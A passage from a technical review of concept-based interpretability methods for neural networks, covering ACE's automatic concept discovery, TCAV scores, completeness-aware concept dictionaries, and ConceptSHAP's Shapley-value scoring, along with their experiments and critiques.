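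The rules are meant to exclude clusters that arise by accident. If one police van is parked on a lawn, the lawn may produce many similar segments that form a tight cluster, but grass has nothing to do with police vans in general. The third condition is rather lenient. The average cluster has 7,250 / 25 = 290 segments, so a typical cluster meets the condition by size alone, and even the 145 segments from a single photograph could in principle be enough.

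ACE is less likely to find rare concepts. If 5% of the photographs in a category had a watermark, the network might treat it as near-certain evidence for the category, yet only two or three of the 50 photographs would show it. Their few watermark segments would probably be assigned to the edge of a larger cluster and removed when ACE trims it. ACE would therefore be unlikely to reveal this shortcut, which a developer would badly want to know about.

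A larger sample might help with this. A reviewer asked why 50 photographs were enough. The authors answered in their NeurIPS reply that TCAV works with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and that 50 photographs sufficed on ImageNet, "possibly because the concepts are frequently present" in them. This is a reason to expect enough examples of common concepts, but not of uncommon ones.

These numbers may need to change for other data. Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*, used the same approach on a network that outlines parts of the heart in scans. Only about 10% of each scan showed the heart, so they cropped the scans first. They adjusted the number of superpixels by hand, settling on at most five per image, used 65 clusters instead of 25, and changed the ranges in the frequency rules. They also proposed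 a comparison that kept every cluster, in case the rules were removing interesting ones. ACE builds its dictionary without anyone labeling concepts, but people still make choices that determine which concepts it can contain.

### Ranking the clusters

ACE uses each surviving cluster in place of the photographs that an analyst would have collected by hand, and computes the cluster's concept vector and TCAV score in the usual way. The TCAV score differs slightly from importance as Ghorbani and colleagues defined it, because a concept can raise the class score without being necessary.

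The choice of counterexamples may matter here too. The published code for *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) uses folders of randomly selected ImageNet images, supplied by the user, as counterexamples. The positive examples are enlarged pieces on a grey background, so a classifier could separate the two groups partly by detecting grey. Every concept vector would then contain some "grey border" along with its real content. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in ACE. Posada-Moreno and colleagues avoid it by preparing their random patches the same way as their concept patches.

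The ranked list can also contain duplicates. In one category, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should form a single "ocean" concept. Merging them would hide a real distinction if the network makes one, but otherwise listing all three wastes two places in a top-five list. TCAV scores each concept separately and doesn't divide the credit among duplicates, so three ocean entries look like three reasons for the prediction.

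More duplicates appear when an analyst looks at several categories, because ACE runs separately on each one. White wolves and Samoyed dogs, for instance, each get their own "white fur" concept. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), who built *ConceptExplainer* for browsing ACE's concepts, note that the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of categories. At 25 clusters each, the thousand ImageNet categories could produce up to 25,000 entries. *ConceptExplainer* clusters the concepts again to group duplicates, which also helps show why the network might confuse white wolves with Samoyeds.

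### Can people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories and tested the results on people and on the network. In the first experiment, which tested coherency, thirty participants saw six images at a time and had to pick the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for Broden, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

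ACE's clusters look at least as uniform as concepts that people labelled, but both scores are so close to 100% that the test was too easy to show which is better. Trimming also contributed to the result, because ACE shows only the 40 most typical segments from clusters that average 290, and these look more uniform than the whole cluster would.

The second experiment tested whether people found the concepts meaningful. Thirty participants saw two sets of four segments, one from a single concept and one chosen at random from the same category, and picked the more meaningful set. They chose the set from a single concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most frequent words. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

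The NeurIPS reply reports a lower figure for agreement between pairs of participants, who gave the same answer on only 5.8 of the 15 questions on average, or 39%. This is compatible with the 56% result, because if 56% of people use one word and the rest scatter, the chance that two random people agree is not much more than 0.56 × 0.56, or 31%. The 39% figure is closer to what a user of the dictionary needs to know, which is whether a colleague would give the same entry the same name. Participants also saw the whole photographs that the segments came from, which probably made naming easier.

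In a later, much less favourable test, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 online participants a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same category it belonged to. With ACE's concepts, participants were right 43% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and they marked only 46% of the concepts as recognisable. This task is harder than spotting an odd image out because the wrong answers come from the same category, so near-duplicates such as two kinds of ocean would lower accuracy. The highlighted region also need not be a typical example of its concept. The researchers were also comparing ACE with their own method. Even so, a concept dictionary loses much of its advantage if people recognise fewer than half of its entries.

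All of these experiments test how people react to pictures, so coherent, easily named clusters from a category's photographs would pass them even if the network used none of those clusters.

### Does the network use them?

To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two ideas that *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defined for regions of a single image. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In one example, some of a seal's whiskers and part of its face were enough for a classifier to be over 90% confident, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal from them.

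The versions for concepts are:

- The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict the category.
- The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

Finding the exact sets would mean trying every combination of concepts, and 25 concepts have over 33 million combinations. Ghorbani and colleagues instead added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score and measured the accuracy. They took 1,000 validation images from the 100 categories, segmented them as before, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. Adding the top five concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For comparison, they also plotted the results for a random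 order and the reverse order.

This experiment is much better evidence of faithfulness than the experiments with people, because it changes the input and observes the network's output. It supports the claim that ACE's top-ranked concepts cover regions that the network depends on. Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from it.

Every segment joins some concept, however poor the match. If the dictionary has no entry for a police logo, the segment with the logo might join "van door". Adding back all the concepts restores the whole image, so accuracy must return to its original level. The test therefore can't detect that a concept is missing from the dictionary.

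Concepts also differ in size. If the top five cover most of the object, removing them would ruin the prediction regardless of why they ranked highly. Comparing with a random order controls for the number of concepts removed but not for the area they cover. A more general objection to deletion tests is that images with holes are unlike anything the network saw in training.

Later versions of the test gave ACE weaker results. Grobrügge and colleagues used 500 images from ten categories and plotted accuracy against the share of hidden pixels to control for area. When they started with a fully hidden image and revealed concepts in order of importance, ACE's performance was "near-random". The comparison was somewhat unfair to ACE because its TCAV scores give one ranking for the whole category, while the researchers' own method ranks concepts separately for each image.

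*FACE* (2025), which introduces a newer way of extracting concepts, summarizes the test with one score for insertion and one for deletion. The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve as concepts are restored, where 1 is best. ACE scored 0.691 on ImageNet and 0.502 on COCO, another image collection, while three later methods scored between 0.861 and 0.971. For deletion, ACE's 0.510 on ImageNet was slightly better than one later method's 0.484, although the paper's text describes ACE as substantially worse than all three. Both scores are defined for dictionaries that can rebuild the network's activations, which ACE's can't, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the others.

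In their last experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network could recognize a category from its concepts without their normal arrangement. For each category, they made 100 images by scattering examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the categories, and more than 40% for over half of them. Chance is 0.1%, since there are a thousand categories (the paper misprints it as 0.001%). Zebra skin, the patterns of king snakes and lionfish, and basketball jerseys were each enough for the right answer.

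The stitched images are strong evidence that these pieces carry information the network uses, and that for some categories it hardly relies on the object's overall shape. Other research has also found such networks biased towards texture. But the experiment has no comparison with stitched images of low-ranking concepts. The network might recognize zebras fairly well from any four pieces of zebra photographs, so the result supports the dictionary's contents more than their ranking. In almost half of the categories, the network got no more than about 40% of the images right, so the arrangement of the pieces, or something missing from the top four concepts, presumably matters there.

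### Jerseys, backgrounds and shadows

To explain why jerseys ranked above the ball for the category "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 basketball photographs from the training data and found a jersey in 48 of them. Training on such photographs does little to make a network distinguish the sport from the clothing. The stitched images support this explanation, since the network still classified jerseys without a game around them as "basketball".

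The evidence that the ball matters less is weaker. In a photograph of a whole court, the ball may be smaller than the smallest segments, which average 1.25% of the image, so SLIC could merge it with part of the crowd. The ball's cluster would then be noisy, which might partly explain its low score. A direct test would be to erase the ball from some photographs and the jerseys from others.

In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) used ACE in a similar way. They retrained Inception-V3 to recognise plant diseases from photographs of single leaves, and it reached 95% accuracy on test images. For many diseases, the top concepts were the spots and blotches an expert would look for. But some high-scoring concepts were pieces of background. The photographs of apple scab had an even, light purple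 background, while those of spider mite damage on tomatoes had a darker, grey-brown one. Shadows beside the leaves also scored highly, possibly because the network confused them with the dark patches some diseases cause. In the categories where the network performed worst, the top concepts were mostly background.

Like the jerseys, a light purple background is a concept an analyst might not think to test. Researchers can use the scores to decide what to test next, for example by photographing diseased leaves against a different colour. The scores alone don't prove that the background drives the predictions, especially as a plain piece of background on a grey border is an unusual input for a network.

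## Learning a dictionary that preserves the model's predictions

Several concepts can each have a high TCAV score without together accounting for the model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) address this by training the concept vectors so that the model can still classify its inputs from the concept scores alone. They describe the method in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, the revised version of the paper that introduced ConceptSHAP.

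### From an input to concept scores

The method starts by dividing each input into parts. In a convolutional network, each position in an internal layer depends on only one region of the image, its receptive field, and each of these regions is a part. Yeh and colleagues give the example of the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. For a 224 × 224 image, this layer produces a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, so the image has 49 parts, each a 164 × 164 square. The squares overlap heavily and each covers more than half of the image, so they are much coarser than ACE's superpixels. For text, a part is a run of ten consecutive words. If every number in the layer depends on the whole input, the input has just one part.

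Let φ(xₜ) be the activations for part t, scaled to length 1, and let the dictionary be m vectors c₁, …, cₘ, also of length 1. The concept scores take four steps:

1. Take the inner product of φ(xₜ) with each concept vector. Since both have length 1, this is their cosine similarity.
2. Set every value below a threshold β to 0. A high value means that the part resembles the concept, but below some point a low value means only that it doesn't.
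3. Divide the m values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that together they have length 1.
4. Join the values for all T parts into one list, v(x), of T × m numbers.

For example, suppose a part has inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with three concepts, and β is 0.2. Trimming gives 0.6, 0 and 0.3. This vector has length √0.45, or about 0.67, and dividing by it gives final scores of about 0.89, 0 and 0.45.

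The third step is for numerical stability, but it also discards information about how strongly a part matches the concepts. A part that matches only the first concept gets the scores 1, 0 and 0 whether the match is 0.9 or 0.3.

### Measuring completeness

The second part of the model, h, takes activations as input, so it can't use the concept scores directly. A small network g therefore converts the T × m scores back into T × d numbers in the format of the original activations, and h classifies the result with its weights unchanged. In the experiments, g has two layers and 500 hidden units. In the VGG-16 example, a dictionary of 50 concepts would replace 25,088 activations with 2,450 scores.

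Yeh and colleagues keep h instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores. This makes the result depend on the model they are explaining, and training g takes much less computation than training a new second half of the model. However, g can still do much of the computation that turns concept scores into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja object that a surrogate, the function that turns an explanation back into a prediction, represents the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Nobody can run a two-layer network like g in their head, so they argue that g hides part of the difficulty of understanding the model.

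The completeness score compares the accuracy of this reconstructed model with the accuracy of the original:

η = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − a) / (accuracy of f(x) − a)

Here a is the accuracy of random guessing, and "best" means with the best possible g. Suppose a model sorts photographs into 50 classes with an accuracy of 0.90. Guessing would give 0.02. If the model reaches 0.80 when it works from the concept scores, the completeness is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.78 / 0.88, or about 0.89. Without subtracting a, a useless dictionary would still score above zero, and on a two-class problem it would score above 0.5.

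In practice, researchers train one g and measure accuracy on validation data, so a low score can mean that the concepts leave something out or that g didn't train well. The choice of layer also matters. Yeh and colleagues start near the output and move back until they reach a layer the user is "happy with", a criterion that a NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper called extremely subjective. The reviewer also asked how the score depends on the architecture of g, the number of concepts and the threshold β, and was satisfied with the authors' reply.

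### When one missing concept costs everything

Yeh and colleagues use a small artificial model to show why a set of concepts needs its own score. The input has m independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each feature is a concept, and Φ leaves the input unchanged.

With all m concepts, g can recover the input exactly, so the completeness is 1. This changes if one concept is removed. With three features, for example, the two remaining concepts might show that the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The output is then 1 if the third feature is 0, and 0 if it is 1. Both cases are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is one half, the same as guessing. The completeness therefore falls from 1 to 0, even if 99 of 100 concepts remain.

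TCAV scores would miss these concepts. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is a smooth version of XOR for two features. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, so it has opposite effects at the two inputs with output 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first concept therefore gets an uninformative TCAV score of 0.5, even though switching x₁ between 0 and 1 always switches the output when x₂ is 0 or 1.

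Another NeurIPS reviewer thought the XOR model was more pathological than typical, because in most models a subset of the concepts gives partial information. This seems right for image classifiers. The reviewer also worried that if a concept helps only when all the others are present, gradual training has little to guide it towards any of them.

### The training objective

Accuracy is awkward to train on, because it stays constant until a prediction flips. The method instead maximises the logarithm of the probability that the reconstructed model gives to the correct class, plus a regulariser R that favours understandable concepts:

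maximise over c₁, …, cₘ and g: log h_y(g(v(x))) + R(c)

R(c) = λ₁ · (average of φ(xₜ)·cₖ over each concept's K nearest parts) − λ₂ · (average of cⱼ·cₖ over all pairs of different concepts)

Here h_y is the probability of the correct class y, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two terms.

The λ₁ term moves each vector towards the K training patches, or ten-word spans, that already resemble it most. A person will later name the concept by looking only at these parts, so the term rewards vectors with a tight group of real examples. K is half the average number of examples per class, or about 270 for the animal photographs described below. Training in small batches uses a proportionally smaller K.

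The λ₂ term penalizes the average similarity between pairs of concept vectors, so that the dictionary doesn't describe one thing many times. Since every vector has length 1, the sum of cⱼ·cₖ over all pairs equals the squared length of c₁ + … + cₘ, minus m. The penalty therefore depends only on the length of the vectors' sum, and two identical vectors don't raise it if the others balance them out. This may be one reason why the animal dictionary contained so many duplicates.

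In the version published at NeurIPS in 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues report training the vectors and g together by gradient descent. The model being explained stays fixed, which keeps the amount of computation low. On one graphics card, discovering and scoring the concepts took about three hours for the animal photographs and under 20 minutes for the film reviews.

The two weights control how much accuracy the method gives up for understandable concepts. Yeh and colleagues set both to 0.1 for film reviews and to 10 for animal photographs, where the deeper network made training harder. They advise choosing large weights that still give a completeness above roughly 0.95. Following this advice nearly guarantees high reported completeness, so it is more informative to ask how understandable the concepts are at that level. The completeness term is still necessary, because completeness on the animal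 photographs was much lower when they trained the vectors with the regulariser alone.

### Why principal components are not enough

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and much simpler way to summarise activations with a few vectors. It finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and the first m of them rebuild the activations with the smallest possible squared error. PCA would be an obvious choice if a dictionary only had to preserve information.

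Yeh and colleagues prove in an appendix that it is even the best choice under certain conditions, provided that completeness uses squared error instead of accuracy. The proof assumes the following:

- The second part of the model, h, preserves distances, so any two activation vectors are exactly as far apart as the corresponding outputs.
- The model is perfect, giving probability 1 to the correct class of every validation example.
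- Each input has one part, the concept scores are plain inner products, and g is linear.

PCA minimises the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Since h preserves distances, PCA also minimises the squared distance between the model's outputs before and after rebuilding. The original outputs equal the correct labels, so this distance is the squared error of the rebuilt outputs against the labels.

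The authors call these assumptions "extremely stringent", and the first two are even stricter together. A perfect model gives every squirrel photograph the same output, so if h also preserves distances, they must all have the same activations. The dataset then shrinks to one point per class, which leaves little for a concept dictionary to explain. In a real network, h maps very different squirrel photographs to nearly the same output, and it can turn a tiny difference in activations into a different answer.

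A weaker link between rebuilding activations and preserving predictions holds for real networks. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, assume only that the distance between two outputs of h is at most L times the distance between the corresponding inputs. The error in the model's outputs is then at most L times the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. A dictionary that rebuilds the activations well enough therefore also preserves the predictions.

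A dictionary can preserve the model's predictions even when it reconstructs the activations poorly, which is the best argument for training on predictions. Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on output error with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The actual error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it at an earlier point, partly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that had little effect on the output. PCA captures the largest variation in the activations, including variation that doesn't affect the output of h, whereas a dictionary trained for completeness can leave that variation out.

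### Animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tried the method on Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They used 26,905 photographs for training and 2,965 for evaluation, and explained an Inception-V3 network with a test accuracy of 0.9. They trained 70 concept vectors, then removed near-copies by dropping one of any two vectors whose inner product was above 0.95. This removed almost a quarter of the vectors and left 53.

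All 50 classes share one dictionary of 53 concepts, whereas ACE would build a separate dictionary for each class. One concept, whose nearest patches show grass, is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another shows oval heads with large, round, black eyes and is shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A third shows more rectangular heads and matters for bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas.

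Some concepts are backgrounds, including sky or sea, sand, and a grey surface that looks like an asphalt road. The training objective rewards any concept that helps recover the label, so finding these backgrounds among the concepts doesn't prove that the network relies on them.

The published gallery of concepts is probably flattering, because for each class it shows only the three most important concepts among those whose nearest patches resemble the vector especially closely. The paper's only user study used a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes and did not cover the animal concepts. One NeurIPS reviewer wanted a test on the animal photographs or ImageNet, and another suspected that k-means or PCA would produce a similar-looking gallery.

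The film reviews come from IMDB, a dataset of reviews labelled positive or negative. The model was a four-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.9. The method learned only four concepts, which had a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 from the concept scores, roughly one percentage point below the model's.

This is less impressive than it sounds because the model has only two possible answers, and a single well-chosen direction near the output of such a model can be enough to reproduce its predictions. Four concepts for two classes is also more concepts per class than 53 for 50 classes.

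Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts could change the model's predictions. For each concept, they took the 500 ten-word phrases closest to its vector, picked five at random, and appended them to every test review. Before this, the average prediction was 0.516, where 1 is positive.

| Concept | Some frequent words in its phrases | Average prediction after appending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.103 |
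| 2 | not, too, even | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.678 |

Each concept shifts the prediction in the direction its words suggest. A reviewer pointed out that the experiment lacked a control, such as appending random words, because a review with five stray phrases at the end is unlike anything in the training data and might shift the prediction for that reason alone. The authors' reply resolved the reviewer's concern. The results also count against that explanation, since unusual input alone would presumably push all four averages the same way.

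A different limitation seems more serious. Appending "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" would lower the score given by any competent sentiment model, whatever its internal concepts. The test confirms that the model treats phrases near the first vector as negative. The dictionary also suggests that the model distinguishes direct attacks on a film (concept 1) from milder complaints (concept 2), which the test doesn't show.

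### Many dictionaries with the same completeness

Many dictionaries can share the best completeness score because the score depends mainly on the concept vectors' span, the set of all their linear combinations. We can see why by first ignoring the trimming and normalisation. The scores for one part are then s = Cᵀφ(xₜ), where C is the matrix whose columns are the m concept vectors.

Multiplying C by any invertible m × m matrix A mixes the vectors and changes the scores to s′ = (CA)ᵀφ(xₜ) = Aᵀs. Since A is invertible, s = (Aᵀ)⁻¹s′, so a new g can recover s and then continue as the old g did. It passes the same activations to h, so the predictions and the completeness don't change. The new g doesn't need to be larger, because the first layer of g already multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can absorb (Aᵀ)⁻¹.

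Suppose a police-van dictionary contains one vector for tyres and one for logos, with scores s₁ and s₂. Replacing them with their sum and difference gives new scores s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. The new dictionary is equally complete, because s₁ is half the sum of the new scores and s₂ is half their difference. But a person looking at the highest-scoring patches for the sum vector might see tyres, logos or both. The difference vector stands for "tyre and no logo", which people would not normally list as a concept.

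With the definition that Yeh and colleagues give in their 2022 overview, which has no trimming or normalisation, this argument holds exactly.

The original method also normalises and trims the scores, which changes the argument somewhat. Normalisation makes little difference, because it removes only the overall size of the scores, and the proportions in s′ still determine the proportions in s. Trimming can destroy information. If the tyre score is 0.2 and the logo score is 0.5, the difference is −0.3, which trimming turns into 0, and g can no longer recover the original pair. Trimming therefore favours vectors whose useful information lies in high positive scores, though the advantage may be small. For the animal photographs β was 0, so the method trimmed only negative values. On the synthetic shapes, completeness and the match with the true concepts both stayed above 0.93 for every β from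 0 to 0.3.

The choice among the tied dictionaries depends mostly on the regulariser, which can only partly settle it. No patch looks like a tyre minus a logo, so the difference vector has no close neighbours and the λ₁ term counts against it. The sum vector is harder to rule out. Suppose the tyre and logo vectors are perpendicular, and many patches show both equally strongly. The activations of such a patch point midway between the two vectors, so their inner product is 1 with the sum vector (scaled to length 1) but only 0.71 with the tyre vector or the logo vector. If tyres and logos usually share a patch, the regulariser will favour the sum vector. With patches that cover half the image, this must happen often.

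In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study when a method is guaranteed to recover the individual concepts without labels. PCA does so if the concepts are uncorrelated, differ in how much they vary, and lie along perpendicular directions in activation space. Independent component analysis drops the last condition but requires the concepts to be statistically independent, with at most one normally distributed. For concepts that tend to occur together, their guarantees require assumptions about how images are formed, for example that each concept affects different pixels. They note that neither ACE nor the method of Yeh and colleagues has any such guarantee.

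Concepts in photographs are usually correlated. In one of Leemann and colleagues' examples, a network mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. An explanation helps here only if it has separate entries for darkness and for the lantern. The completeness-trained dictionary did very well on synthetic shapes, but those shapes appeared independently of each other, so its success is little evidence that it can separate correlated concepts such as lanterns and darkness.

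Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a dictionary has high completeness but its concepts make no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain. The network may equally be using tyres and logos while the dictionary contains mixtures of the two, which would give the same completeness score. The 2022 overview points out that random directions also carry some predictive information, and Kumar and Ahuja later found that this way of measuring faithfulness fails a basic check with random vectors.

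### True labels and the model's own answers

Both accuracies in the completeness formula are also measured against the correct labels, so the score never directly compares the reconstructed model with the original. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the model classifies 900 correctly and the reconstruction 800, which gives a completeness of 0.89. We can't tell from this score how often the two make the same prediction.

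At best, the reconstruction is right only where the model is right and repeats all 100 of the model's mistakes, so they agree on 900 photographs. At worst, it gets those 100 photographs right and fails on 200 that the model got right, so they agree on only 700. Even a completeness of exactly 1 would guarantee agreement on only 800 photographs. If the reconstruction were more accurate than the model, the score would exceed 1.

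The difference matters most to someone investigating errors. If the model classifies a police van as an ambulance, a faithful reconstruction should make the same mistake, but the completeness score is higher if the reconstruction predicts "police van".

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) argue that a measure of what influences a model shouldn't depend on the true labels. For example, measuring how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions doesn't require knowing whether the applicant repaid. When they analyse completeness, they replace the labels with the model's predictions. Kůr and colleagues similarly use the model's full outputs. They also allow any function of the concept scores to make the prediction, which separates the information in the concepts from how well one particular g predicts.

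This flaw is easy to fix, and one method for text classifiers does so. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) change the training objective so that the probabilities computed from the reconstruction match the model's own. They also measure how often the reconstruction and the original model give the same answer.

Their results show that a dictionary can be nearly sufficient to reproduce a model's predictions even when hardly any single concept in it is necessary, a limitation that the repair doesn't address. As a baseline, they used the method of Yeh and colleagues to learn ten concepts for BERT, a language model they had trained to classify IMDB reviews. The reconstruction agreed with BERT on 95.84% of reviews, but removing a single concept changed this figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average.

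Zhao and colleagues conclude that such concepts merely correlate with the prediction. Redundancy might explain the result equally well, because ten vectors for a two-way choice could easily repeat the same signal, so that removing one would leave the signal in the others. The method Zhao and colleagues propose adds a term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. On the same task, it raised the average change to 9.47 percentage points, while agreement with BERT fell to 94.53%, but the method had been trained to increase the same change that the test measured. Under either explanation, a high completeness score is no evidence that the model depends on any particular concept in the dictionary.

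## Scoring the concepts: TCAV scores and Shapley values

A dictionary's completeness doesn't show which of its concepts matter, so each concept also needs its own score. The TCAV score and ConceptSHAP measure different things and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same concept.

### The TCAV score

Let h_k(Φ(x)) be the model's score for class k on image x, and let v be a concept vector of length 1. Kim and colleagues measure how sensitive the class score is to the concept with a directional derivative:

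S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_k(Φ(x) + εv) − h_k(Φ(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(Φ(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k gives how fast the class score changes with each activation, and its dot product with v, S(x), is the rate of change in the concept's direction. If S(x) is 2, moving the activations by 0.01 along v raises the class score by about 0.02.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative:

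TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

If the derivative for "striped" is positive on 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score over repeated runs differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that tightens the threshold to allow for multiple tests. With 500 runs, this test can detect very small differences. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily. Passing therefore shows that a concept's effect is consistent, but the effect may still be tiny.

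The test can also mislead when a concept has no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a derivative of zero counts the same as a negative one. A concept whose derivative is zero on every image would get a TCAV score of 0, as if it lowered the class score every time, and that score would pass the significance test. Derivatives of exactly zero are presumably rare in real networks.

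### Signs without sizes

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose concept A has a derivative of 0.001 on every zebra photograph, while concept B has a derivative of 5 on 60% of them and −0.01 on the rest. Concept A scores 1 and concept B scores 0.6, although B has a far larger effect on most of the photographs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores size and mention that a different measure could include it.

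Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, which is less sensitive to small errors when a derivative is close to zero. They divide each derivative by its standard deviation, which measures how much the derivative would vary if the analyst collected new examples and recomputed the vector. Each image then contributes the probability that a standard normal variable is below the resulting ratio, t. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true derivative is positive. An image with t = 3 contributes 0.999 and one with t = 0.1 contributes 0.54, whereas both would count as 1 in the ordinary score.

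Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split the random photographs into batches and average the scores. They recommend training one vector on all the examples. They prove, under a Gaussian model of the errors, that a version of their score has the same expected value as the batch average and no larger variance.

This makes the score more stable, but the score still doesn't measure importance. With more examples, the standard deviation shrinks, so t grows and P(t) approaches 0 or 1 for any nonzero derivative. Given enough examples, concept A would still score close to 1 and concept B close to 0.6.

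The TCAV score can be even cruder at the last internal layer of a typical classifier. There, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every image. The derivative is then positive for all the images or for none, and the TCAV score from any one vector can only be 0 or 1. Fel and colleagues treat the derivative as one of many attribution methods that can be applied to concepts instead of pixels. They prove that, at this layer, multiplying the gradient by the amount of the concept in the image gives the best possible order for removing or adding concepts. The multiplication also gives a concept, such as a logo, a score of zero for any image that doesn't contain it.

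### Dividing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP starts from the completeness score η of every subset of the dictionary. For a dictionary of m concepts, Yeh and colleagues define the score of concept cᵢ as

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain cᵢ, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which the concepts in S, and no others, come before cᵢ. The second bracket is the completeness gained by adding cᵢ to S. The formula therefore averages the gain from adding cᵢ over every order in which the concepts can be added, one at a time, to an empty dictionary.

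This is the Shapley value with completeness as the payoff. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a paper on saliency maps, restates the standard result that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. For concepts, they are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the completeness of the whole dictionary.
- **Symmetry:** two concepts get the same score if they add the same amount to every subset of the other concepts.
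- **Dummy:** a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets a score of 0.
- **Additivity:** if one completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under those two.

The axioms govern only how to divide completeness among the concepts. If completeness is a poor measure of what the model does, for instance because it compares predictions with the correct labels, dividing it fairly doesn't fix that.

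Yeh and colleagues find the concepts that matter for one class, such as squirrels, by computing completeness on the squirrel photographs alone and dividing it among the concepts with the same Shapley formula. They keep the function g that they trained for all classes. The overall completeness is the average of the per-class values, weighted by the number of photographs in each class. Because Shapley values are additive, each concept's overall score is the same weighted average of its per-class scores.

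A per-class score uses only photographs of that class, so it doesn't count photographs of other classes that the model mislabels as that class. Suppose a model sorts equal numbers of cats and dogs. Without any concepts, the reconstructed model has to give every photograph the same answer. If that answer is "cat", it already labels every cat correctly, so no concept can improve its accuracy on cats. A concept that helps it recognise dogs would raise the score for dogs, but would lower the score for cats if it made the model label even one cat as a dog.

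### Estimating the scores by regression

A dictionary of m concepts has 2ᵐ subsets, so each extra concept doubles the number. The four film-review concepts have 16 subsets, and the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion. Each subset also needs its own g, because a subset's completeness depends on the best reconstruction from its concepts.

Yeh and colleagues therefore use KernelSHAP, a regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 for scoring input features. It measures completeness for a sample of subsets and fits the equation

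η(S) ≈ s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + sₘzₘ

where zᵢ is 1 if S contains concept i and 0 if it doesn't. The fitted coefficients are the estimated scores, and they have to add up to the completeness of the full dictionary. Each subset has a weight of

(m − 1) / [C(m, |S|) · |S| · (m − |S|)]

where C(m, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight, since they show most directly what a concept adds alone or what is missing without it. If the regression includes every subset, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. With a sample, they are approximations.

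The published film-review scores don't quite satisfy the efficiency axiom. They are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901, while the completeness of the four concepts is 0.97. One possible cause is that retraining g gives a slightly different accuracy each time.

### Both scores on an XOR model

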